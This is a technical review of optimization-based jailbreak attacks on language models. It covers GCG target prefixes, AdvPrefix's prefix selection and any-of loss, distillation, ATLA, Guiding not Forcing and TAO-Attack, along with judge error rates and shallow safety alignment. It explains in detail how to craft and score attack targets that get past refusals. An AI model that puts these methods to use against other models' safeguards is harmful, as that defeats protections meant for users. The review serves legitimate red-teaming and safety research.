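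Other researchers have since found similar errors in the HarmBench judge. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that the judge wrongly flagged 22% of harmless responses and missed 12% of harmful ones on a standard set of 300 examples. With those error rates, an attack that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 29% of the time, because the judge would count 22% of the failed attempts as successes. An attack that really succeeds 80% of the time would appear to succeed about 75% of the time, so a real improvement of 70 points would look like 46.

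An automated score can be far too low as well as too high. Gao (2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled responses from HarmBench's validation set. The HarmBench classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses, but 16.5% of the responses it flagged were harmless. Three general chat models, prompted to act as judges, caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. If the true success rate were 50%, the rate measured by the classifier would be about 58%, while the rate measured by the chat model that missed the most would be only 3% or 4%.

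The largest of these audits, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), covers 6,642 human-labelled responses from four open models under several kinds of attack, including GCG. It found that judges did only slightly better than chance on average. This can be consistent with agreement rates near 90% because the samples were very different. People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already scored as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that judges get right. The main comparison also used equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, so guessing would be right half the time. The near-chance result therefore applies to difficult cases, which matter most when a model tends to agree and then give a poor answer.

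The same audit found that attacks with many attempts benefit especially from false positives. One attack it covers makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and a single false positive is enough to count the attack on that request as a success. If a judge had a 1% false positive rate and its errors were independent, 100 harmless responses would produce at least one false positive 63% of the time.

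### Which failures count

Much of the disagreement about the standard prefix is over whether an attack counts as successful when the model stops refusing or only when it gives a full answer. If only direct refusals had counted as failures, GCG would have scored 96% on Gemma-2 and about 28% on Llama-2. Under Zhu and colleagues' stricter rule, it scored 11.2% and 13.0%. The same outputs therefore make Gemma-2 look much easier to break than Llama-2 under the first rule and slightly harder under the second.

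The looser rule still suits a developer who wants to know about any response in which safety training failed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* takes a similar approach, labeling partial compliance as harmful and, like the HarmBench classifier, accepting instructions that wouldn't work. But Zhu and colleagues wanted to find target prefixes that lead to complete answers, and a rule like this can't show whether a prefix does that.

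Even their stricter rule doesn't measure danger directly. They note that none of the models gave materially harmful information that was unavailable elsewhere on the internet, even with the improved prefixes. A success under their rule means the model gave a detailed and realistic answer to the request, which doesn't show that the answer would have helped anyone cause harm.

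## How AdvPrefix selects prefixes for each model

A target prefix can fail because the model writes it but doesn't go on to give a full answer, or because the search finds no attack prompt that makes the model write it. "Sure, here is" had both problems on newer models. AdvPrefix, a method by Zhu and colleagues, keeps the usual loss and search algorithm and changes only the target text, which a program chooses separately for each victim model and request.

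AdvPrefix generates many candidate prefixes, removes the unusable ones, gives each remaining one two scores, and selects one or more. It runs once for each pair of model and request, and the attacker can reuse the selected prefixes in later attacks.

### Where the candidates come from

Most safety-trained models refuse highly harmful requests, so Zhu and colleagues generated prefixes with models whose safety training other people had removed. They sampled several answers to each request at a high temperature, which makes less likely tokens come up more often, and cut each answer off at different points to get prefixes of different lengths.

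An opening that is ordinary for one model can be very unusual for another. The program therefore uses the victim model's probabilities to influence the wording as the other model generates candidates, which keeps them close to the victim's style. This tends to lower the negative log-likelihood (NLL) that the victim assigns to them.

Simple rules then add small variants, such as a contracted form of the same phrase, and the program removes duplicates and anything that begins with a refusal. The later steps don't depend on where the candidates came from. Zhu and colleagues note that the candidates could instead come from handwritten rules or from base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions.

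### Will the model continue with a harmful answer?

The first criterion favours prefixes that usually lead to a complete and faithful answer. Let $t$ be a candidate prefix for request $x$, $c$ the model's continuation, and $r$ a judge that returns 1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The attacker would like to know

$$q(a,t) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(\cdot \mid a,\,t)}\big[\,r(x,\; t \text{ followed by } c)\,\big],$$

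which is the success rate once the model has written the prefix in response to attack prompt $a$. The relevant $a$ is the optimized prompt, and that doesn't exist yet. To find the exact value for 100 candidates, the attacker would have to run 100 full optimizations, which would defeat the purpose of selecting a prefix beforehand.

Zhu and colleagues therefore use a simple handwritten prompt instead of the optimized one. They prefill the victim model's answer with the candidate prefix, sample 25 continuations, and measure the share that the judge accepts. This share, the prefilling success rate, is their estimate of $q$.

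AdvPrefix tests the estimate by plotting it against the attack success rate (ASR) after optimization. It tries three handwritten prompts: the request alone, the request with an instruction about how to begin the response, and the request with the unoptimized suffix that GCG starts from. Each point in the plot is one attack, and the points cover four victim models and 50 requests. The estimate and the ASR correlate, although the handwritten prompt alone often could not make the model write the prefix.

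But a correlation across models and requests is limited evidence that prefilling success helps to choose between prefixes for the *same* model and request, which is what the program has to do. Suppose that every prefix for an easy request has a prefilling success rate near 0.8 and an ASR near 0.7, while both rates are near 0.1 for every prefix for a hard request. The plot would slope upwards even if prefilling success didn't help predict which of two prefixes for the same request would have the higher ASR.

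The plot could also understate how well the estimate works. The ASR after optimization includes attacks in which the search never made the model write the prefix. Those attacks are unrelated to $q$, so they add scatter that a plot of $q$ itself wouldn't have.

The estimate is likely to be too high when the optimized prompt makes the model write the prefix without making it likely to keep complying afterward. *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes optimizers that lowered the usual loss by including part of the target text in the attack prompt, which encouraged the model to repeat it. Llama-2 was especially prone to return to refusing after these prompts. An attacker couldn't detect this problem from a high prefilling success rate measured with a different prompt.

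### Can an attack prompt elicit the prefix?

The second criterion favours prefixes that are easy to make the model write. Here the attacker would like to know the prefix's NLL under the optimized prompt. Zhu and colleagues use its NLL under the initial prompt $a_0$ instead:

$$\text{initial NLL} = -\log p(t \mid a_0).$$

This takes one pass through the victim model and needs no sampling or judge.

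A small change in a prefix's wording can greatly change the loss an attack starts from. For one harmful request, Thompson and Sklar found that Llama-3-8B had a probability of about 4 in a million of starting with "Here" and about 8 in a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) of starting with "Sure". The corresponding NLLs are 12.4 and 32.5, so an attack that targets "Sure" has to reduce the loss on the first word by about 20 more than one that targets "Here".

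The formula uses the prefix's total NLL, not its average per token, so adding tokens to a prefix can never lower its score. Thompson and Sklar average over tokens in their version of the usual loss. This makes no difference when the target is fixed, because every attack prompt's loss is divided by the same number, but averaging can reverse the ranking of prefixes of different lengths. A 10-token prefix with a mean NLL of 1.5 has a total of 15, while a 30-token prefix with a mean of 1.0 has a total of 30. Averaging would favour the longer prefix, even though the model is far less likely to produce it in full.

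The evidence that a low initial NLL leads to a low final NLL is fairly weak. When Zhu and colleagues removed "Sure" from the target on Llama-3, the final losses fell, but that was one wording change on one model. The initial NLL also doesn't show how quickly the search will reduce the loss. Two prefixes can both start with an NLL of 15 and respond very differently to the available token swaps, for instance if one prefix's whole NLL comes from a first token that no swap seems to make more likely. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some optimizers need a well-shaped loss landscape, which their selection doesn't take into account.

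Both scores describe the model before optimization changes the attack prompt. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) makes the related criticism that the pool of prefixes stays fixed once optimization begins.

### Trading one criterion against the other

The two criteria often conflict. Longer prefixes tend to have higher prefilling success rates, perhaps because the model has already committed itself to more of the answer, but they also have higher initial NLLs. Zhu and colleagues combine the two in a weighted sum, which amounts to

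$$\text{score} = w \,\ln(\text{prefilling success rate}) - \text{initial NLL}.$$

A higher score is better. They tuned the weight $w$ on a validation set and used 20 in all their experiments. Here are three invented candidates:

| Prefix | Prefilling success rate | Initial NLL | Score with w = 20 | Score with w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 8 | −40.2 | −168.9 |
| B | 0.60 | 15 | −25.2 | −66.1 |
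| C | 0.80 | 30 | −34.5 | −52.3 |

With a weight of 20, the program chooses B. Prefix A is the easiest to elicit but has a low success rate, and C's better success rate doesn't make up for its much higher NLL. With a weight of 100, the program chooses C. In this example, B has the best score for any weight between about 6.4 and 52, so the weight doesn't need to be exact.

Because the score uses the logarithm of the success rate, doubling the rate always adds the same amount, whether from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.4 to 0.8. When the weight is 20, that amount is about 14 points. A prefix that never succeeds has a score of minus infinity, so the program can't choose it, however easy it is to elicit.

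The weight of 20 is easier to interpret when compared with a weight of 1. With a weight of 1, the score would be the logarithm of the product of the prefix's probability and its success rate. If the same prompt were used for both measurements, that product would be the chance, before any optimization, that the model writes the prefix and then gives a harmful answer. A would win by this measure. But optimization makes every prefix much more likely, so the initial difference in probability matters less by the end.

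Suppose the search removes 95% of each prefix's NLL and the success rates stay the same. The chance of success through a prefix is then its success rate times $e^{-0.05 \times \text{NLL}}$, which is about 13% for A, 28% for B and 18% for C. Ranking prefixes by this chance gives the same order as the score with a weight of 20. If the search removes 99% of the NLL, the matching weight is 100, and the chances are 18% for A, 52% for B and 59% for C.

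Zhu and colleagues didn't derive their weight this way, but the calculation fits their remark that prefilling success can take priority when the attack is stronger, such as GCG with a long attack prompt. It also shows a limitation of using a single fixed weight, since the search won't remove the same share of NLL for every model, request and prefix.

The scores are also noisy. With 25 samples, a prefix whose true success rate is 0.20 will quite often succeed three times instead of five, which gives a measured rate of 0.12 and lowers its score by 10 points. Losing two successes lowers the score much less for a prefix with a rate near 0.60. Choosing the best of many candidates also favours prefixes that got lucky samples, so the selected prefix will, on average, do a little worse than its measured rate suggests.

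### An objective that accepts any of several prefixes

A harmful answer can begin in many ways, so the attack doesn't need to insist on one. In the multiple-prefix version of AdvPrefix, the program selects a set $T$ of prefixes and the attack minimizes

$$L_{\text{any}}(a) = -\log \sum_{t \in T} p(t \mid a).$$

This is an *any-of objective*, because the sum inside the logarithm is the probability that the answer begins with any one of the selected prefixes. With one prefix, the formula reduces to the usual loss. Zhu and colleagues used four prefixes per request in their experiments.

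It is easy to confuse this with adding up the separate losses:

$$L_{\text{all}}(a) = -\sum_{t \in T} \log p(t \mid a).$$

Suppose two prefixes have probabilities 0.30 and 0.001 under the current attack prompt. The any-of loss is $-\ln 0.301$, or about 1.20. The sum of the separate losses is about 8.11, and most of it comes from the unlikely prefix.

The two objectives can lead the search in opposite directions. Imagine that one token swap would raise the first probability from 0.30 to 0.60, while another would raise the second from 0.001 to 0.01:

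| | Any-of loss | Sum of separate losses |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 1.20 | 8.11 |
| First prefix raised to 0.60 | 0.51 | 7.42 |
| Second prefix raised to 0.01 | 1.17 | 5.81 |

The first swap scores better on the any-of objective and would make the model begin with a selected prefix about 60% of the time. The second swap scores better on the sum of losses but would leave that probability at 31%. If a model always used the first prefix, its any-of loss would be zero, but the sum would be infinite because the second prefix would have zero probability.

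Adding up the logarithms makes sense when every target has to work. Zou and colleagues did this when they trained one suffix for several requests, because the suffix had to work on all of them. When the targets are different prefixes for the same request, only one has to work.

The gradient of the any-of loss also shows why the search follows the easier prefix:

$$\nabla L_{\text{any}} = -\sum_{t \in T} \frac{p(t \mid a)}{\sum_{s \in T} p(s \mid a)} \, \nabla \log p(t \mid a).$$

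Each prefix's influence is proportional to its current share of the total probability. In the example, the first prefix has 99.7% of the influence and the second has 0.3%. With the sum of separate losses, each would have a weight of 1.

The choice of additional prefixes matters because the search may concentrate on one that is easy to elicit but leads to a harmful answer only 10% of the time, and ignore a slightly harder one that works 80% of the time. The objective would then be misspecified in the same way as the original. To guard against this, Zhu and colleagues first identify a reference prefix, then take the top candidates among those whose prefilling success rate is at least as high as the reference's.

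AdvPrefix also requires that no selected prefix be the beginning of another. Suppose the set contained "Here is", with probability 0.9, and "Here is a guide", with probability 0.6. Every answer that begins with the longer phrase also begins with the shorter one, so the formula would count those answers twice. The sum would be 1.5 and the loss about −0.41, although the probability of beginning with either phrase is 0.9. If no prefix is the beginning of another, an answer can begin with only one prefix in the set, so the sum can't exceed 1.

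For any given attack prompt, the direct benefit of adding prefixes is small. Four equally likely prefixes together have four times the probability of one, which lowers the loss by $\ln 4$, or about 1.4, compared with an initial NLL of 15 or 30. The larger potential benefit is that the search can settle on whichever prefix turns out to be easiest, since the initial NLL can only estimate which one that will be. The extra computation is modest because Zhu and colleagues arrange the prefixes so the model can score them all in one pass.

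### Why the target is still a prefix

A more direct objective would estimate how often an attack prompt produces a harmful answer, without a target prefix, but that takes many samples. In the AdvPrefix experiments, GCG tested 512 prompts per step for 1,000 steps. Sampling 25 answers per prompt would mean generating and judging 12,800 answers per step, or 12.8 million per run.

Zhu and colleagues also considered predicting the rest of an answer from the model's internal state. Existing techniques could predict only a few tokens ahead, while a judge often needs hundreds of tokens to recognize a sarcastic or incomplete answer. A fixed prefix avoids this problem because its probability can be computed exactly without generating text. AdvPrefix still samples answers to see what follows each prefix, but it does this before the search starts. With 100 candidates, it would need 2,500 answers.

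Sampling new answers for every candidate prompt takes too much computation, but an attack can use whole answers with less. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) uses up to four responses per step, cut to 128 tokens during the search. A judge scores the responses, and the attack then looks for a prompt that makes the more harmful ones more likely and the others less likely. It uses the same responses to compare all the candidate prompts in a step, so it doesn't need new ones for each prompt.

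### Comparison with distillation

In July 2024, five months before the AdvPrefix paper, Thompson and Sklar replaced most of the standard target with text suited to the victim model. They used *distillation*, in which one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher was a copy of the victim model that they had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The student was the victim model itself, but they kept its weights fixed and changed only the attack prompt.

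The teacher writes the first part of an answer to the request. The attack aims for the exact wording of the first few tokens, much as GCG does. For the rest, it compares the two models' probabilities for *every* possible next token. If $p_T$ is the teacher's distribution, $t_1,\dots,t_K$ the text it wrote, and $v$ any token in the vocabulary, the comparison over $K$ tokens is

$$L_{\text{distil}}(a) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\,\log p(v \mid a, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

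(The formula in *FLRT* has the two models in the opposite order. The order here fits the paper's statement that the loss equals, up to a constant, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.) A second version of the attack compares the models' internal activations instead of their output probabilities.

Thompson and Sklar preferred this for several reasons. The objective puts less pressure on the attack to force one exact wording, because it also counts the victim's agreement with the teacher about reasonable alternatives. The victim is also more likely to be able to produce text that came from a modified copy of itself. They add that distillation extracts more information from each text, which makes the attack more efficient.

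The usual prefix objective is a special case of this loss. If the teacher always generates the same prefix, it assigns a probability of 1 to each token of that prefix and 0 to every other token. The inner sum then has only one nonzero term at each position, and the loss becomes the mean NLL of the prefix.

Zhu and colleagues argue that this special case is often the better choice. Matching a teacher with many possible answers may require many samples, while a fixed prefix is the only sample needed. An attack prompt may also be unable to make the victim match a broad distribution, but the search could evidently find prompts that elicit a well-chosen prefix, since their own losses came close to zero. One teacher's distribution is also still a single target, so it can be overconstrained in a way the any-of objective avoids.

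The sampling argument is less convincing in practice than in theory. Thompson and Sklar's method uses only one partial answer from the teacher for each request, yet they reported success rates above 93% on AdvBench for Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also improved the optimizer and allowed longer attack prompts, so it's unclear how much the distillation contributed.

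Although their formulas differ, both methods use a compliant model to find out how a harmful answer might begin, and both get targets specific to the victim and the request. AdvPrefix also tests whether the unmodified victim will continue from each candidate. Thompson and Sklar's attack doesn't test this beforehand, but it keeps comparing the victim with the teacher beyond the opening words, which gives it some control over the part of the answer that a prefix objective ignores.

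### The cost of selection and the role of the judge

Zhu and colleagues list computation as a limitation of AdvPrefix, since the program has to sample and judge many continuations before the attack can begin. With 100 candidates per request and 25 continuations per candidate, selecting prefixes for 50 requests would take 125,000 continuations for each victim model. The attacker has to do this only once per request for a given model, but has to repeat it for a new model.

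The judge's mistakes are a more serious concern because they affect which prefixes the program selects. Suppose prefix D leads to a harmful answer 40% of the time and the judge grades its answers correctly. Prefix E succeeds only 10% of the time, but its failures are long, unfaithful answers, and the judge wrongly accepts half of them. E's measured success rate is then 55%, and the program will choose it over D if their NLLs are similar. Because the program searches many candidates for high scores, it can end up selecting prefixes whose answers the judge misgrades, even if such mistakes are occasional and might matter little in an ordinary evaluation.

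Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to select prefixes and to evaluate the finished attacks, so the evaluation could repeat the error that led to the choice of E. Their human labels covered only responses to GCG with the standard prefix. New prefixes can produce new kinds of failure, and the judge may not agree with people as well on those. They rescored some of the attacks with HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which helps to catch errors specific to their own judge. It is less useful for catching errors that judges share, because all three of those judges had accepted the gardening answer. Measuring the error directly would require people to label responses to the selected prefixes.

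## Loosening the target or penalizing what follows it

Between early 2025 and early 2026, three groups took the opposite approach to AdvPrefix, keeping a mostly handwritten target and changing how the attack scores it. Some changes relax the need for an exact wording, while others penalize refusals or useless answers. All three groups also changed the target or the prompt, so it takes some work to isolate the effect of the new scoring.

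### Giving unlikely tokens more weight

GCG averages the loss over the target's tokens, which can hide one very unlikely token. Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, proposed an attack called ATLA that weights each token by its own loss. If $\ell_i$ is the negative log-likelihood of token $i$, the new loss is

$$L_w(a) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\alpha}}.$$

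A smaller $\alpha$ makes the weights more unequal. When $\alpha = 1$, each weight is inversely proportional to the token's probability, so a token at 1% gets 99 times the weight of a token at 99%.

The two invented prompts from earlier had the same mean loss, although the first token had a probability of 0.01 under prompt A and 0.55 under prompt B. With $\alpha = 1$, the weighted losses are 3.87 for A and 0.25 for B.

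The weights also change which swaps the search accepts. Suppose a swap doubles A's first-token probability to 0.02 but lowers each later token from 0.99 to 0.95. The ordinary total loss rises from 4.80 to 4.89, so GCG would rank the new prompt below the old one, but the weighted loss falls from 3.87 to 2.81. Zhou and Wang's position-based weights never differ by more than a factor of two, which is much too little to have this effect.

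Wang and Qi also wanted suffixes that work on new requests. They noticed that the high-loss tokens in a target are mostly about format, such as "Sure" and "step", while the words about the request are easy to predict. A suffix that concentrates on format should therefore depend less on the request. They trained 100 suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat, each on a single request, and 30 of them worked on more than 80% of new requests, compared with 9 for GCG. (The prompts in this test also told the model to start with "Sure".)

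ATLA's second term penalizes the token "I", because most refusals contain it. For a target of $m$ tokens, the penalty is

$$L_I(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p(\text{“I”} \mid a, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

This sum covers only positions inside the target. If the model were certain to write a target that doesn't contain "I", both terms would be zero, even if it then refused. ATLA's scoring therefore makes the model less likely to refuse instead of writing the prefix, but it doesn't address misspecification.

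It also does little about overconstraint, because it puts less pressure on tokens that are already easy and more on whichever word is unlikely under the model. Llama-3 rarely opens with "Sure", so that word would get most of the weight, although an attacker could avoid this by choosing another word.

Wang and Qi tested ATLA on 200 AdvBench requests. On Llama-2, it succeeded on 99.5% of them in an average of 41 iterations, compared with 66.0% and 534 iterations for GCG. On Vicuna and Mistral, GCG already succeeded at least 97% of the time. A response counted as a success if it contained no stock refusal phrase and then passed a toxicity classifier and a human check.

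ATLA's ablation removed the weighting and the penalty on "I" one at a time. In each case, the search took longer and the suffixes worked on fewer new requests. Both terms seem useful, but no run removed both and kept ATLA's target. That target differs from GCG's. It agrees, restates the request, announces numbered steps and continues with ten tokens that a language model wrote. Some of the 33-point gain on Llama-2 could come from this new text. The comparison methods did not include AdvPrefix.

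Wang and Qi acknowledge that the format also led some responses to give numbered instructions when the request had asked for a computer program. A judge that requires faithful answers might reject these responses.

### Telling the model how to begin

In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) focus on transfer, where an attack prompt optimized on one model (the source) also works on others. They argue that the standard objective contains two "superfluous constraints" that tie a prompt to its source model.

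The first is the *response pattern constraint*. The loss requires one particular opening, although nothing in the prompt asks for it and a jailbroken model might naturally begin another way. The second is the *token tail constraint*, which arises because the loss also scores the target's later tokens. These often depend on a model's formatting habits. Llama-3 tends to put step headings in bold after a blank line, whereas Llama-2 uses plain text after a single line break.

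Yang and colleagues removed the first constraint by adding an instruction to the prompt that tells the model which words to start with, and the second by scoring only the first two tokens of the target. They also put the optimized text before the request, because scoring two tokens was enough for the search in that position but not when the text came after the request.

They optimized 100-token prompts on 20 HarmBench requests, tested them on 200, and judged the results with the HarmBench classifier. Their GCG baseline already had an opening suited to each source model. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs, and transfer rates are also averaged over seven other models.

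| | Llama-3 as source | Transfer from Llama-3 | Llama-2 as source | Transfer from Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 31.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% | 20.5% |
| Two-token scoring only | 25.8% | 14.1% | 20.7% | 18.6% |
| Instruction only | 51.0% | 44.8% | 81.7% | 49.3% |
| Both | 85.2% | 50.3% | 77.8% | 49.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement in transfer came from the instruction, which is a change to the prompt. Scoring fewer tokens didn't help by itself, which is unsurprising because two tokens give the search very little guidance about the rest of the answer unless the prompt supplies it.

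Two-token scoring seemed to help on Llama-3 once the instruction was included, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The 51.0% figure has a standard deviation of 25 points across runs, and Yang and colleagues report 71.8% for what appears to be the same setting in a separate test of how many tokens to score.

Every model in the transfer test also receives the instruction, so the weaker ones might follow it with little help from the optimized text. The paper doesn't report a run with the instruction but without the optimized text, which would show how much the instruction contributes.

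Xiao and colleagues later reran the method with Llama-2 as the source and found a much smaller gain, with average transfer rising from 52.5% for GCG to 59.1%. On the five models both teams tested, the guided attack averages 65% in the original paper and 60% in the rerun, while GCG averages 27% and 49%. The two sets of results therefore differ mainly in the GCG baseline. Xiao and colleagues used 20-token suffixes, but this doesn't obviously explain the difference, since Yang and colleagues had found that 100 tokens worked better for GCG too.

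The method addresses overconstraint, because the loss ignores the wording after the second token, but not misspecification, since a model can write two agreeable tokens and then refuse. The HarmBench classifier also accepts many unfaithful answers, so these success rates can't show whether such answers became less common. Yang and colleagues cite AdvPrefix but don't compare their method with it.

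### Penalizing the rest of the answer

*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses misspecification directly with a two-stage loss. Both stages include text that follows the target prefix.

In stage one, the attack rewards the prefix $t$ and penalizes a refusal $r$ that follows it:

$$L_1(a) = -\log p(t \mid a) + 0.2\,\log p(r \mid a, t).$$

The attack collects refusals by sending the victim model the request with random suffixes and saving three of its replies, each cut to at most 20 words. It works on one refusal until the loss levels off, then moves to the next.

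Stage two starts when the model writes the target prefix. The attack then takes the continuation $c$ that the model has just produced, up to 50 words, and makes it less likely:

$$L_2(a) = -\log p(t \mid a) + 0.2\,\log p(c \mid a, t).$$

This is meant to remove what Xu and colleagues call pseudo-harmful answers, such as code that has an alarming function name but does something safe. If refusals appear in three consecutive steps, the attack returns to stage one.

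The printed algorithm penalizes $c$ without checking whether it is harmful. This makes sense if the attack stops at its first success, as the reported iteration counts suggest, because any continuation it penalizes must then be a failure.

Each penalty applies to one exact text, although a model can refuse or go off topic in many ways. The saved refusals are also replies to prompts without the agreeable prefix, and a model that has already agreed would probably refuse in different words, perhaps starting with "However".

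The penalty also has no lower limit. Reducing a refusal's probability from $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, to $e^{-60}$ lowers the loss by 10, while raising the prefix's probability from 1% to 100% lowers it by only 4.6. The search could therefore spend many steps on a refusal that the model would already almost never give.

The attack still did well in tests. Xu and colleagues compared it with I-GCG, starting both from the same suffix and allowing at most 1,000 iterations per request. They judged the answers using a list of refusal phrases, GPT-4 Turbo and manual review.

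| Victim model | I-GCG | TAO-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 68% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-0.2 | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100% | 100% |

A suffix optimized on Vicuna also worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 30% for I-GCG's suffix. It worked on at most 8% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models.

TAO-Attack also has a new search method, which shortlists tokens by how closely a swap follows the gradient's direction before considering the size of the change. In the Llama-2 ablation, GCG with I-GCG's templated target reached a 55% success rate, and adding the new search raised this to 65%. The next run reached 100%, but it both added the stage-one penalty and dropped the template. Adding stage two kept the success rate at 100% and reduced the average number of iterations from 261 to 243.

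Xu and colleagues credit the jump from 65% to 100% to stage one. Another of their experiments points to the target instead. When they put the template back into the complete attack, with both penalties active, success fell to 65%. All of the runs below use the new search:

| | Ordinary loss | Both penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Templated target | 65% | 65% |
| Ordinary agreeable target | not reported | 100% |

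Adding both penalties did not change the success rate when the template was used, but changing the target while keeping both penalties changed it by 35 points. The ablations lack a run with the ordinary target and no penalties, which would show whether the penalties are necessary with that target. Every rate in these ablations is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a small sample of about 20 requests.

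The damage from the template is surprising because Jia and colleagues had found that it raised GCG's success on the same model from 54% to 82%. Xu and colleagues think making a model admit harm conflicts with its safety training. The iteration limit may also have contributed. Jia and colleagues' templated runs took 955 iterations on average, so a limit of 1,000 could have stopped some searches before they reached the longer target.

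Llama-2 is also a poor model for testing these penalties. In Zhu and colleagues' GCG runs, it mostly refused outright, so there was little for either stage to fix. Gemma-2, which gave many unfaithful responses, would have been a better test. TAO-Attack also does not address overconstraint, because it still rewards one exact prefix and by default enters stage two only after a full match. Its baselines do not include AdvPrefix.

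### Can scoring replace a better target?

ATLA's weighting and two-token scoring affect only whether the model starts as the attacker wants. If most continuations from a prefix are useless, neither method steers the search away from them. TAO-Attack can discourage bad continuations, but only one at a time and only after the model has produced them or something similar. A well-chosen prefix makes useless continuations less common from the start.

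Changing the scoring more thoroughly can work better than selecting prefixes. Geisler and colleagues' attack has a judge score several sampled answers at each step. They compared this objective with maximizing the likelihood of AdvPrefix targets, which they generated for Llama-3-8B in about five minutes per request on two H100 GPUs. Their objective did better, by an especially large margin on a version of the model with an added defence called circuit breakers. Their attack still uses an example answer to guide the search, and they found that an AdvPrefix target worked well in that role.

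The less compute-intensive scoring changes therefore look like additions to a good target, and nothing in the three papers suggests that they can replace one. How much they would add to a selected prefix is unknown. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) complain in *TROPT* that researchers often test a new optimizer together with other changes, such as a different objective. Their open-source toolkit separates the model, loss, optimizer and target, so a researcher could run AdvPrefix targets with and without a refusal penalty while holding everything else fixed.

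## What alternative prefixes show about safety training

When GCG wrote the whole 40-token attack prompt, Zhu and colleagues raised its success rate on Llama-3 from 14% to 80% by replacing the standard prefix with a selected one. They take this as evidence about safety training as well as the attack. They suspect that developers used the well-known "Sure, here is" in fine-tuning to teach newer models either to avoid it or to correct themselves after it.

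A safety-trained model almost never begins a harmful answer on its own, so developers have to create harmful openings to train it to recover from them. If they create only familiar ones, the model may not learn to recover from others. The models recovered much less often from the selected prefixes, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the training did not generalize.

AdvPrefix states its conclusion about safety training in a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker is that safety training "does not generalize to all unseen prefixes", which a few working prefixes are enough to show. The stronger, in the abstract, is that it "struggles to generalize to unseen prefixes". AdvPrefix's results alone can't support this claim about unseen prefixes in general, because the program picks prefixes for their high prefilling success. Suppose a model recovers from 95 of 100 unfamiliar prefixes. AdvPrefix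 would choose among the other five, and the attack would do well even though the training had generalized to the 95.

### Longer prefixes as a rival explanation

The selected prefixes may work simply because they are longer and contain more of the harmful answer, which leaves the model fewer natural ways to refuse. Longer candidates did tend to have higher prefilling success rates. This explanation doesn't depend on which phrases the developers used in training.

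The results on Llama-2 fit this explanation. Llama-2 never gave an incomplete response in the GCG runs, so it shows little sign of having learned to correct itself. Yet the attack success rate against it still rose from 42% to 73% in the same setup. On Llama-3.1, where self-correction was common, the rate rose by only 12 points.

Removing "Sure" from the target on Llama-3, so that it began with "Here is", left attack success rates the same or slightly higher. If the model had learned to recover only from the exact phrase containing "Sure", the new target should have avoided that recovery. The model could still have learned to recover from a broader pattern, such as any agreeable phrase followed by the request, and fail outside it.

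It is also unclear how reliably newer models recover from the familiar phrase. *Sockpuppetting*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports results for a small set of prefilled prefixes, counting an attack on a request as successful if any of them worked. The success rate was 22% on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B, so the oldest of the three models was the most resistant.

The set improved on the standard prefix by at most 38%, so the standard prefix alone must have succeeded at least 52% of the time on Llama-3.1. Zhu and colleagues found that prefilling the standard prefix did little better than GCG, which scored about 17% on that model. A stricter judge and harsher requests in their tests could explain much of the difference. If so, the evidence for self-correction depends heavily on how researchers score the answers.

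An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying familiarity and length independently. Outsiders don't know which phrases a developer used, so researchers would have to create the familiarity themselves. They could train a model to recover from one family of prefixes and keep another family out of the training. Each family would need short versions that stop at the restated request and long versions that continue equally far into the answer. Prefilling all of them would keep the optimizer from affecting the result. These invented success rates show what each explanation predicts:

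| Prefilled prefix | If training doesn't generalize | If length is what matters |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, short | 10% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar, short | 60% | 10% |
| Familiar, long | 10% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar, long | 60% | 60% |

AdvPrefix roughly compares the top row with the bottom row, where the predictions are identical. Testing the middle rows would settle the question. The researchers would have to sample the prefixes at random, since choosing the most successful ones would bring back the selection problem. They should also train a second copy with the families swapped, in case one family is harder to recover from.

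### Safety training in the first few tokens

Both explanations assume that a model can reliably refuse at the start of an answer and still comply once the answer is under way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that this was typical of models at the time. They call it *shallow safety alignment*, meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer.

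Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. Prefilling its answers with a short refusal phrase reduced that to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore seem safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

Qi and colleagues tested whether real safety training works this way by comparing the chat model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at each position in harmful answers. The probabilities differed far more at the first few positions than at later ones.

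Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse after it has started to comply. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to comply and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so once those reliably begin with a refusal, it almost never penalizes what the model would have written after a harmful opening.

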